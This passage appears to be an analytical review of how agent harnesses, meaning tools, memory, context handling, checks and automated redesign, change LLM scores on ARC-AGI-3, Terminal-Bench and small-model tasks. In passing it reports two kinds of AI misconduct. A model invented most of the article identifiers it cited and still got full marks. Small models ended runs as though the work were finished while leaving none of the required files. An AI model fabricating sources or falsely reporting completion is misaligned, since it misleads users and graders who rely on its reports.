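The most dramatic claim about a single tool concerns editing. Many harnesses require the model to reproduce the old text exactly and then supply the new text, so an imperfect copy makes the edit fail. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the programmer Bölük (writing as _can1357, 2026) changed only the edit tool. In the new format, each line carries a short code computed from its content, and the model uses these codes to specify which lines to change.

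Septryana (2026), in notes on the post, reports that Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% to 68.3% with the new edit format. For Grok 4 Fast, accuracy stayed the same and token use fell by 61%. Zhang and colleagues list the change as a roughly tenfold improvement, but that figure fits only Grok Code Fast 1, the most extreme case. To gain that much from a new edit format, the model must already have been able to write most of the fixes, so its old score mainly measured its trouble with copying text. These numbers come from the format's own designer, some of them through a second-hand summary, so they are weaker evidence than SWE-agent's tests of its editor.

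Vercel, a web-hosting company that also sells tools for building agents, found that its internal agent d0 did better with fewer tools. The agent turns questions in plain English into database queries. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (2025) reports that d0's success rate, using Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 80% to 100% after the company replaced a set of specialised tools with two, one for shell commands and one for running the query. Zhang and colleagues put the original number of tools at 15, but Vercel's published code lists 17.

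Those percentages come from five questions, so the improvement is one extra correct answer. Average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds and average token use from about 102,000 to 61,000. These drops are more informative, but they also come from only five questions. The reported averages also seem inconsistent with the individual runs. Vercel gives an average of about 12 steps per question for the old agent but says its worst run took 100 steps, which alone would make the average of five runs at least 20.

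Vercel also removed much of the prompt engineering and let the model read the data documentation directly, so the number of tools was not the only change. The company warns that the new design worked only because that documentation was already good.

A month later, Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (2026), a test run with Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software, reported contrary results. It compared agents answering questions about GitHub issues and pull requests. An agent with a database tool got 100% right, one with a shell 52.7%, and one with simple tools for searching and reading files 63.0%. The shell agent used about seven times as many tokens as the database agent.

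Some of that gap came from faults in the test. Commands timed out because the shell tool was slow with 68,000 files, and five questions had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. The gap narrowed considerably once these faults were fixed. An agent with both the shell and the database then became the most reliable, because it ran a query and checked the result against the files, though it used about twice as many tokens as the agent with only the database. "Fewer tools" is therefore poor general advice. The tools removed from Vercel's first agent summarised documents the model could read for itself, but a shell agent without a database has to improvise one.

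Added tools can also help modestly. Zhang and colleagues report that WarpGrep, a separate agent that searches code for the main model, raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, by 2.1 to 2.2 points. The data come from Morph, which sells WarpGrep. They also report that WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If both models had it, they must have been nearly tied beforehand, because their gains differed by only about a tenth of a point. If only one had it, the reversal doesn't show that WarpGrep suits one model better than the other.

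### Tools that the model writes for itself

A code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, allows a model to build tools that the harness's designers never planned. Fox and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games whose rules the player has to discover. The public set has 25 games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the level's score is

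$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

An agent that completes a level with twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more in the total.

The PRO-LONG harness adds only a searchable log file to an ordinary coding agent. After every action, it records the action, the agent's plan and the resulting board without summarising them. The agent can then search the file with its tools. With at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it.

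Fox and colleagues also varied the tools while keeping the log. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1%, about the same as the fully equipped agent without a log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, then Python raised it to 38.3%, and the ability to write and edit files raised it to 41.2%. So most of the benefit required both the log and the ability to run code on it. The model can use Python both to search the log and to simulate the game, and this test doesn't separate the two uses. The 2.9-point gain from writing and editing files is within the uncertainty of the final score (plus or minus 3.5 points).

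In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote functions that predicted the effect of each move, then ran a breadth-first search over the positions of both blocks and found routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. GPT-5.5 wrote both the search and the functions it relied on, whereas in the reachability example engineers supplied the search algorithm and the model only looked up arrows.

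The log also made the agent less dependent on its context window. When Fox and colleagues made Codex compact its history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the score with the log did not fall (44.3% at 64,000 and 41.2% at 244,000), while the agent without a log got worse. They also had agents play five games in a row of the dungeon game NetHack and scored the best of the five. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% when it kept its log from game to game and 13.5% without one. Kimi K3, running under mini-SWE-agent, averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without one.

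A specialised harness called WorldModeler scored higher than PRO-LONG, reaching 45.1% with GPT-5.5. Its prompt of around 600 lines instructs the model to build a simulator. PRO-LONG came within four points of that score with a prompt of about 30 lines and 5.8 times fewer tokens. All these scores are for public games, and two of the models were released after the benchmark, so training may have given them some advantage.

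GPT-6 Astra went further in building its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a trial of the model in PRO-LONG, which is separate from the two harnesses ARC Prize uses for official scores. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, represent the game's state, search for solutions and plan moves, and it kept notes in files. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it began with `maze_solver.py` for navigation. It added `combat_solver.py` after working out how fighting worked, and `patrol_solver.py` for moving guards. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with what happened on the board.

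ARC Prize treats this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is right for a comparison with humans. But the harness supplied only the interpreter and the log, which a weaker model would also have received, so whether those tools became a working patrol solver depended on Astra.

### When a person is part of the interface

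An interface can also make a model less useful than its abilities allow. In a chat about symptoms, the user decides which details the model receives and what to do with its answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such chats with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

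When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on average and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Relative to the direct prompt, chatting with a person had a leverage of about minus 60 percentage points for identifying conditions. The models had an easier job alone because they got the whole scenario at once, while users often left out important details. Users also did not follow some correct suggestions. These models date from 2024, and a newer one that asked for the missing details might show a smaller drop. Its score on medical exam questions would be a poor guide to how well it helps users, because neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted the failures in the trial.

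## How do memory and context handling change results, as on ARC-AGI-3?

A long task produces more text than a model can take in in one call, so the harness has to drop or shorten part of the history. How it does this can greatly affect scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games on which Fox and colleagues tested their log. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two ways of handling the history. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with one and 98.6% with the other.

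### What the score rewards

The player gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. On each turn it receives the board and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

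The score is called relative human action efficiency. In the formula for a single level given with PRO-LONG's results, the human baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If $S_l$ is the score from that formula for level $l$ and the player completes $k$ of $n$ levels, the score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

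The first term prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished levels. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so clearing the first two levels at human efficiency earns 3/21, or 14.3%. The last three levels are worth 15/21, or 71%. ARC Prize also stops a run once the player has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

These rules make the benchmark unusually sensitive to memory. A player who forgets one of a game's rules can often rediscover it by experimenting, but that uses up actions. Most of the points also come from late levels, which the player reaches only after a long series of actions.

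### Retained reasoning and compaction

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, which puzzled its developer, OpenAI. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the poor result to how ARC Prize's harness handled the interaction history.

The model produces private reasoning before each reply. The harness kept the moves and the short visible notes but discarded the private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model works out on its tenth move that a certain key rotates a block, and that three rotations will open a gate. If its visible reply contains only the key press, the next call includes that key press but no explanation. The model has to infer the rule again, and it may switch plans partway through. When the harness retains the reasoning, it sends it back as part of the history.

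The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI replaced this with compaction, which kept a summary of the earlier play in the context. The difference matters early in a game because boards take up a lot of text. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) later ran Gemini 3.8 Flash with a limit of 175,000 tokens, and the harness had to compact the history about every six actions. The games in those runs lasted 92 to 325 actions.

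With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a leverage of 25 points against ARC Prize's harness. It also produced one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI explains that the model could build on its earlier understanding of the game, so it reasoned less before each move. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, not how much each setting contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

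When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it under two of ARC Prize's own harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, sends back only visible text, drops the oldest turns and invites the model to write notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features that the model's provider designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

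| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Leverage in points | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
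| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter scored 35.9 points higher than the Standard harness at max and 45.1 points higher at high. The gap was even larger at the three lowest settings, reaching 80.5 points at low. The Adapter runs also cost 34% to 60% less at every level.

Extra inference compute does not easily explain the Adapter's higher scores, because it usually means more reasoning or more attempts, either of which would use more tokens, and token use fell. The total cost could be misleading, because a failing run can continue until it reaches the action limit, while a successful run may end early. ARC Prize therefore also compared the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, and the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on those. As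 the bottom row of the table shows, Astra scored 96.7% under the Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. This was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort under the Standard harness, and the run cost less.

A better explanation for the gain is that the model could reuse work it had already done. Under the Standard harness, Astra had to rederive conclusions it had reached a few moves earlier. The Adapter stored those conclusions, much as the search harness in the reachability example stored its list of visited points.

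Price alone would be weaker evidence than token counts, because it also depends on the discount for reused input. A harness that drops the oldest turns changes the start of the prompt and loses that discount. In a synthetic test with short episodes, Lencevicius found that such a harness used 10% to 16% fewer tokens than one that kept everything, but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much.

Small differences within the table mean little because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each result. Chance may explain why Astra did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Alternatively, a model without private reasoning may work out more of its plan in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

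Astra was good at taking notes and invented a compact notation for each game. In one example published by ARC Prize, `P=(24,20), empty, facing west` recorded where the player stood, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. Another listed an ordered series of changes to two mechanisms. These notes probably contributed to its large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol under the Standard harness, although ARC Prize did not test this separately. Under the Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

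Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the correct comparison. Its headline credits the harness alone, but Astra's score required both the better model and the better harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3% in OpenAI's July test. That test used the public games, so the comparison with Astra is rough, but a gap of about 60 points is hard to attribute to the choice of games.

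### Losing information the agent cannot get back

Lencevicius proposes that when a harness drops old text, the agent becomes less likely to succeed if it can't observe the lost information again, and otherwise only has to do extra work.

To test this, Lencevicius generated short episodes in which a fact appears early and the model later has to pick it from ten options. In some versions, the model could use a lookup action to see the fact again. One harness kept the full history and another kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens. The results below are for episodes in which the fact was no longer in the shorter history.

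| Model | Full history, no lookup | Full history, lookup available | Truncated, no lookup | Truncated, lookup available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 200 of 200 | 198 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

Truncation reduced gpt-6-luna's success rate by 92.5 percentage points when the fact was permanently lost, but had no effect when the model could look it up. claude-haiku-5-5 scored zero because it declined to choose any of the ten options, not because it lost more information. gpt-6-luna guessed and was sometimes right.

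The fall to chance level follows from the design, as Lencevicius acknowledges, because a model cannot identify a fact it no longer has. It is more informative that both models looked up the fact when they could and lost no accuracy. For gpt-6-luna, this raised token use on the lookups and the final question by 31%.

Inviting the model to take notes helped only a little. With a truncated history and no lookup, gpt-6-luna's success rate rose from 7.5% to 28.5% when the prompt included the note-taking sentence from ARC Prize's Standard harness. The model answered correctly whenever its notes still contained the fact it needed, but this happened in only 21.5% of episodes, because it usually failed to preserve the fact before it knew it would need it.

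ARC-AGI-3 contains a lot of information that an agent can't simply look up. The board shows where the blocks are now, but not the rule the player inferred thirty moves ago. A programming agent can often recover information by reopening a file. Lencevicius cites a study by Fan and colleagues (2026) of five ways to manage context in programming agents, which found that making dropped text recoverable did not improve accuracy. That would make sense if the agents could already get what they needed from the files. By contrast, Mehta and Datta (2026) found that simply dropping old text cut success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 56.7% to 22.0%. Neither study separated information that the agent could observe again from information that it couldn't, so they only indirectly support the idea that preserving context helps when the agent can't observe the information again.

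Lencevicius also tried to find out which part of the Provider Adapter accounts for its advantage. The experiment used Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and turned the Standard harness into the Adapter in three steps. The first step replaced dropped turns with a summary written by the model. The second removed the invitation to take notes, which the Adapter doesn't have. The third restored the model's own reasoning.

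| Game | Standard | With summaries | With summaries, no invitation to take notes | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| SB26 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

Summaries with notes closed 86% of the gap between the Standard harness and the Adapter, without retained reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes lost about 27 points, and adding retained reasoning then gained about 36. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore partly substitute for each other, since either can carry a conclusion forward, but no configuration had both, so the experiment can't confirm this. In R11L, none of the harnesses got the model past the second of six levels, so better memory did not help with whatever stopped it there.

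These percentages are uncertain because each cell is a single run, and two runs of FT09 under the Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. An earlier FT09 run with summaries and no invitation scored 71.4, but Lencevicius replaced it after raising the length limit for summaries. Counting the earlier run instead would reduce the share due to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. Lencevicius also chose games already known to have a large gap between the harnesses. The most convincing part of the experiment is the sharp improvement from summaries in three of the four games. How much of the effect is due to notes and how much to retained reasoning remains unsettled.

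If memory is the cause, the gap between the Standard harness and the Adapter should widen as a game goes on. ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games fit this prediction. On the first two levels of each game, the model cleared 39 of the 47 levels it reached under the Standard harness and 47 of 50 under the Adapter. From the fourth level onwards, it cleared 15 of 26 under the Standard harness and 63 of 75 under the Adapter. Lencevicius warns against reading much into this, because a run ends at the first level the model fails to clear, so the figures largely reflect where the runs stopped.

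### Which score belongs to the model?

ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the right basis for comparing models. The harness gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve the game, and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. If each provider could supply its own harness, a difference between two scores might come from the harnesses rather than the models.

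OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way its developer trained and deploys it. Its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning in the history, and ChatGPT and Codex both keep it there. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, since the settings raise its scores and belong to the API it recommends to paying developers. But the results above support its factual claim that the old harness held the model back. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI API that lacked features available in Anthropic's.

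A common interface makes comparisons more controlled, but scores still depend partly on the interface. The Standard harness handles memory in a way that disadvantages models that keep their plans in private reasoning and favours those that write good notes. This also makes its comparison with people somewhat unfair, because human players remember why they made their last move. The Adapter score is usually more relevant to someone choosing a model for a product, because the product can use the same features.

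ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels the harness used for each, which is better than choosing one. It could narrow the disagreement further by adding summaries to the Standard harness. Any provider's model can write a summary, and adding them closed most of the gap in Lencevicius's small experiment.

Even the Standard harness has changed. ARC Prize originally told the model only that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, in a copy on a Hacker News mirror, announces a new prompt that explicitly invites the model to include context for later turns. The foundation did not retest six earlier models because it estimated that doing so would cost about $40,000, so their scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

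### Harnesses built for the benchmark

Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that any developer using OpenAI's API can turn on. A harness can also contain strategies for these particular games, and *ARC-AGI-3* excludes such systems from the official leaderboard. The foundation wants to measure how a model handles an unfamiliar problem, without counting the human intelligence that went into preparing the system. To show how meaningless a public score can be, it released a "harness" that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. According to the blog Noqta, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, distinguishes harnesses built to solve it from general settings available to every user of a provider's API.

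ARC Prize's main evidence comes from researchers it hired to build harnesses while they had access to only three of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concludes that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. The example doesn't quite support this, because TR87 was not one of the three games. It does show that the gains carried over very unevenly, which is a good reason not to treat them as a general improvement.

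Results from other harnesses can go on a separate community leaderboard. ARC Prize reviews each submission lightly but normally doesn't verify the score. It may select an exceptional open-source system to test on the semi-private games. The system must finish within 12 hours, cost no more than $10,000 to run, and score within 15 points of its public result.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, shows why that check matters. It compares a 99.95% score for Claude Opus 5 with the model's official 30.16%. The difference of almost 70 points doesn't measure leverage, because the two scores appear to come from different games. The official result is for the 55 semi-private games. The Strands post doesn't name its set, but it mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also notes that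 the official test ran only at high reasoning effort because time was short.

The code in the Strands post adapts the company's toolkit to this benchmark. Strands describes the harness as the one developers use in production every day, which may be true of the underlying toolkit. As in PRO-LONG, the model has a searchable log and can run its own programs. It must write its next moves to a file in the benchmark's format, and the harness sends a reminder if the file is missing. Across the 25 games, the model wrote 734 scripts. The Standard harness allows none of this, so even on identical games, comparing the two would combine the effects of memory, code execution and a different way of submitting moves.

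The post does not state how many attempts the developers made, how much the runs cost, or whether anyone revised the prompt after seeing how the model played. The developers could have tuned the prompt to the public games, which have been available to everyone since March. The result is therefore good evidence that Opus 5 can finish the public games with a log and a code interpreter, but poor evidence of how it would do on games that neither it nor the developers had seen.

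Prior knowledge can greatly raise scores on these games. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Such manuals are a legitimate form of memory if the aim is to help agents share knowledge, but they also remove much of what the benchmark is meant to test, because the second model no longer has to discover the rules itself.

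The public and semi-private games also differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize has changed its position on which are easier. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as materially easier, but ARC Prize now calls them harder in its testing policy. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. No fixed adjustment can therefore convert a public score into an official one.

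### Later scores

By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. Some other recent models scored far lower, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

The page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry and does not name the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, while its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 comes from the Standard harness. The column therefore makes progress between July and September look larger than it was under either harness. The top models also now score so close to 100% that ARC-AGI-3 can hardly measure further gains from better context handling, at least under the harness that produced those scores.

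## What do checks, retries and automatic redesign of the harness add?

A harness can check the model's first answer, return any errors to the model, run the task again or choose among several attempts. All of these require extra calls, and most work well only when checking an answer takes less work than producing one. This is often true of bug fixes, since a project's tests may run in seconds even if the fix took an hour, but usually not of business plans, which can take as much thought to judge well as to write.

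### Checking, retrying and selecting

In verification, the harness runs a check, such as a test suite or a search for the required files, when the model marks the task as finished. If the check fails, the harness sends the model the error and continues the run. A retry starts the task again with a prompt that includes a summary of the earlier attempt and any test result. Best-of-$n$ selection makes $n$ independent attempts and keeps one, chosen by either an outside test or the model itself. In repeat-blocking, the harness compares each tool call with recent ones and stops running a call after a set number of repeats. This works without checking the answer, as long as repeating an identical action is rarely useful in the task.

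Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$ this is 83%, and a perfect check would find the successful attempt. Picking one of the five at random would still give only 30%. An imperfect check falls in between. If it accepts every right answer and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right with probability

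$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $p=0.1$ and $f=0.2$ this is 36%, and no number of further attempts can raise it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how much a reliable check adds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computer terminal tasks for agents. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts per task. When each model chose among its own attempts, the average score rose from 68.2% for a single attempt to 72.3%. Choosing with the benchmark's tests instead raised the average from 67.6% to 82.0%. The second gain is an upper limit because the same tests graded the result, and engineers rarely have access to those.

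Retries depended even more on the tests. With tests, the models solved 87.1% of tasks within five tries, more than with five independent attempts. Five successive attempts without tests raised the average only to 69.3%, and GPT-5.4 did worse than with one attempt. A model that revises its work without outside evidence can build on its own mistake, as Kimi K3 did when it reused a faulty comparison for the game console.

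### Five harnesses on small models

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed test of these controls. It compares Wang and Huang's own harness, Mingbird, which relies on the controls, with pi, mini-swe-agent, Goose and the general coding harness OpenCode. The tests used four models small enough for an 8 GB graphics card. Three are from the Qwen3.5 family, and the fourth is IBM's Granite 4.2, which has 3.7 billion parameters.

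Each of the 18 tasks requires the model to produce specified files, such as a cleaned data table or a report on a manuscript's errors. A program scores the files from 0 to 1, and what the model says about them doesn't affect the score. A run that exceeds its time limit scores zero.

| Model size | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | Goose | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75B | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.112 | 0.186 | 0.012 |
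| 1.9B | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.372 | 0.029 |
| 3.7B | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| 4.7B | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.150 |

Mingbird had the highest average at every size, but at 3.7B it led pi by only 0.005 on the tasks where both had a usable run. If late runs get credit for the files they had already written, pi scores slightly higher at that size (0.869 against 0.841). Mini-swe-agent scored very low mostly because the three Qwen models could rarely follow its strict reply format.

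Absolute scores also varied a lot between rounds of testing. With the same 0.75B model and settings, Mingbird averaged 0.664, 0.503 and 0.431 in three rounds. Its lead over Goose was steadier, at 0.508 and then 0.476 in the two rounds that included both.

Mingbird's central idea was that small models often stop with the work unfinished, so the harness should verify every claim of completion. Its six checks look for problems such as missing files, failing tests and unfinished items in the plan. Small models did often stop early. Across all five harnesses, 127 of 357 usable runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as though the task were done. To find out whether the checks produced Mingbird's lead, Wang and Huang ran it again with all six switched off.

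| Model size | With checks | Without checks | Difference (95% interval) | Mingbird's lead over Goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75B | 0.431 | 0.351 | +0.080 (−0.18 to 0.32) | 0.508 |
| 1.9B | 0.822 | 0.705 | +0.117 (−0.05 to 0.30) | 0.221 |
| 3.7B | 0.910 | 0.907 | +0.003 (−0.03 to 0.04) | 0.484 |
| 4.7B | 0.980 | 0.984 | −0.004 (−0.05 to 0.04) | 0.250 |

The checks added almost nothing for the two larger models. The intervals for the two smaller models are wide enough that a useful gain can't be ruled out. With the 1.9B model, three tasks ended with no files when the checks were off, and none did when they were on. In an earlier ablation with three runs per task, Wang and Huang (2026, *Mingbird*) found a benefit of 0.152 points from a similar set of controls (interval 0.064 to 0.246). That figure is compatible with the new results for the two smaller models but not with those for the two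 larger ones.

### The rule against repetition

Much of the difference at 0.75B came from runs that got stuck. In one task under pi, the model tried to list a folder through the shell. The test machine ran Windows and the folder's path contained a space, so the command failed with "cd: too many arguments". The model issued a folder-listing command 274 times, 273 of them identical, until the repeated errors filled its context window. The same model also began to repeat itself on this task under Mingbird, but Mingbird disabled the repeated call and later cut the context from 7,033 tokens to 2,237. The model then wrote the files and scored 0.786.

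Wang and Huang then removed only the rule that blocks a call after a streak of repeats, leaving Mingbird's other loop guards on. The 0.75B model's average score fell by 0.411 (interval 0.218 to 0.608). Eight of the 18 tasks produced files only with the rule on, and no task produced files only with it off.

They warn that rerunning a task at this size changes its score by 0.37 on average, so the fall could be noise. That seems too cautious, because random changes would partly cancel over 18 tasks, but the version with the rule scored higher on twelve and lower on one. The exact size of the effect is still uncertain because each version ran each task only once.

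A designer's explanation of why a harness works is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests the harness with the relevant part removed. Without the ablations, readers would probably have credited the completion checks for Mingbird's lead, and a team copying the design might have left out the rule that mattered more.

Even the repetition rule does not explain all of Mingbird's lead over pi. Mingbird has a tool for listing folders, so its model did not need the shell command that started pi's loop. Mingbird was also the only one of the five harnesses whose prompt described the Windows system. Only seven tasks remain after excluding those on which pi hit the path error, too few to show whether Mingbird would still lead at this size.

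Wang and Huang also wrote the tasks and the scoring program, and one of them works for the device maker Honor. They fixed the main comparisons in advance and published the tasks and scorer, which leaves less room for bias, but the tasks may still suit their harness. The scoring is also shallow, since 38% of its checks test only whether a file exists. In one literature review, the model running under Mingbird invented 22 of the 28 article identifiers it listed, yet the review got full marks. Two reviewers who didn't know the scores examined 34 outputs with full marks, and both judged the content wrong in eight. The ladder is good evidence about which harnesses get small models to produce the required files, but much weaker evidence about the quality of those files.

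### Harnesses designed by models

Engineers usually improve a harness by reading failed runs, changing something and testing again. A coding agent can do the same. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe this as a search for the harness $H$ with the highest expected score for a fixed model $M$:

$$H^* = \arg\max_{H}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is the record of a run by $M$ under $H$, and $r$ is the score of that run. The search starts with a few existing harnesses. In each round, a coding agent reads the code, scores and full run records of every earlier candidate and writes new candidates. A program rejects those that don't fit the required interface, runs the rest on a set of search tasks and stores the results for the next round. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code with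 Opus 4.6 as the coding agent.

Access to the full run records made a large difference. In a text-classification test, the median candidate harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the designer could read the records, 34.6% when the designer got only the earlier code and scores, and 34.9% when the designer also got written summaries of the runs. Independent proposals made with no search history had a median of 34.0%. A score shows that a harness failed, but the designer usually needs the run record to find the cause.

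Some of the gains carried over to new problems. The selected harness scored 48.6% on held-out examples from the three classification datasets, against 40.9% for ACE, the best human-designed alternative tested. On nine datasets that the search had never used, it scored 73.1% against ACE's 70.2%. A separate search produced a harness that retrieves worked solutions for olympiad mathematics. On 200 unseen problems, it raised accuracy across five models by an average of 4.7 points compared with no retrieval, and 1.3 points compared with a standard keyword search.

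In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues had an agent redesign a harness over repeated rounds and track the effects of its edits. They started with a harness whose only tool was a shell and split it into separate files for the prompt, tools, long-term memory and other parts. With each edit, the agent had to predict which tasks the change would fix and which it might break. The next round compared those predictions with the results and undid edits that had not worked. Ten rounds with GPT-5.4 took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex.

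The search used the same 89 tasks that supplied the final score, and the reported harness is the best version from the run. Both choices tend to raise the score. The Terminal-Bench result in *Meta-Harness* has the same weakness and a smaller lead, 76.4% against 74.7% for one of the harnesses its search started from. *Meta-Harness* defends searching and scoring on the same tasks because splitting such a small benchmark would have left too little feedback for the search. It also reports a check for task-specific text in the harness code, which rules out the crudest kind of overfitting.

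The harness that Lin and colleagues' loop produced had mixed results in other settings. With three models from other companies, it scored 5.1 to 10.1 points higher than the starting harness, though these tests used the same 89 tasks. On the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score only from 75.2% to 75.6% (two more problems), while using 12% fewer tokens.

In their ablation, most of the benefit came from outside the prompt. Adding only the new memory to the starting harness gained 5.6 points, and adding only the new tools gained 3.3. Extra control code between the agent's steps gained 2.2, and the new system prompt alone lost 2.3. Together these add up to 8.8 points, but the complete harness gained 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to overlap, because several parts had the agent recheck its work, which used up steps on long tasks.

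The designing agent was also much better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. A third of the fixes it predicted happened, about five times the rate for random guesses. It predicted only 11.1% of the tasks that its edits broke, compared with 5.4% for random guesses.

### Twenty-seven harnesses, each revised twice

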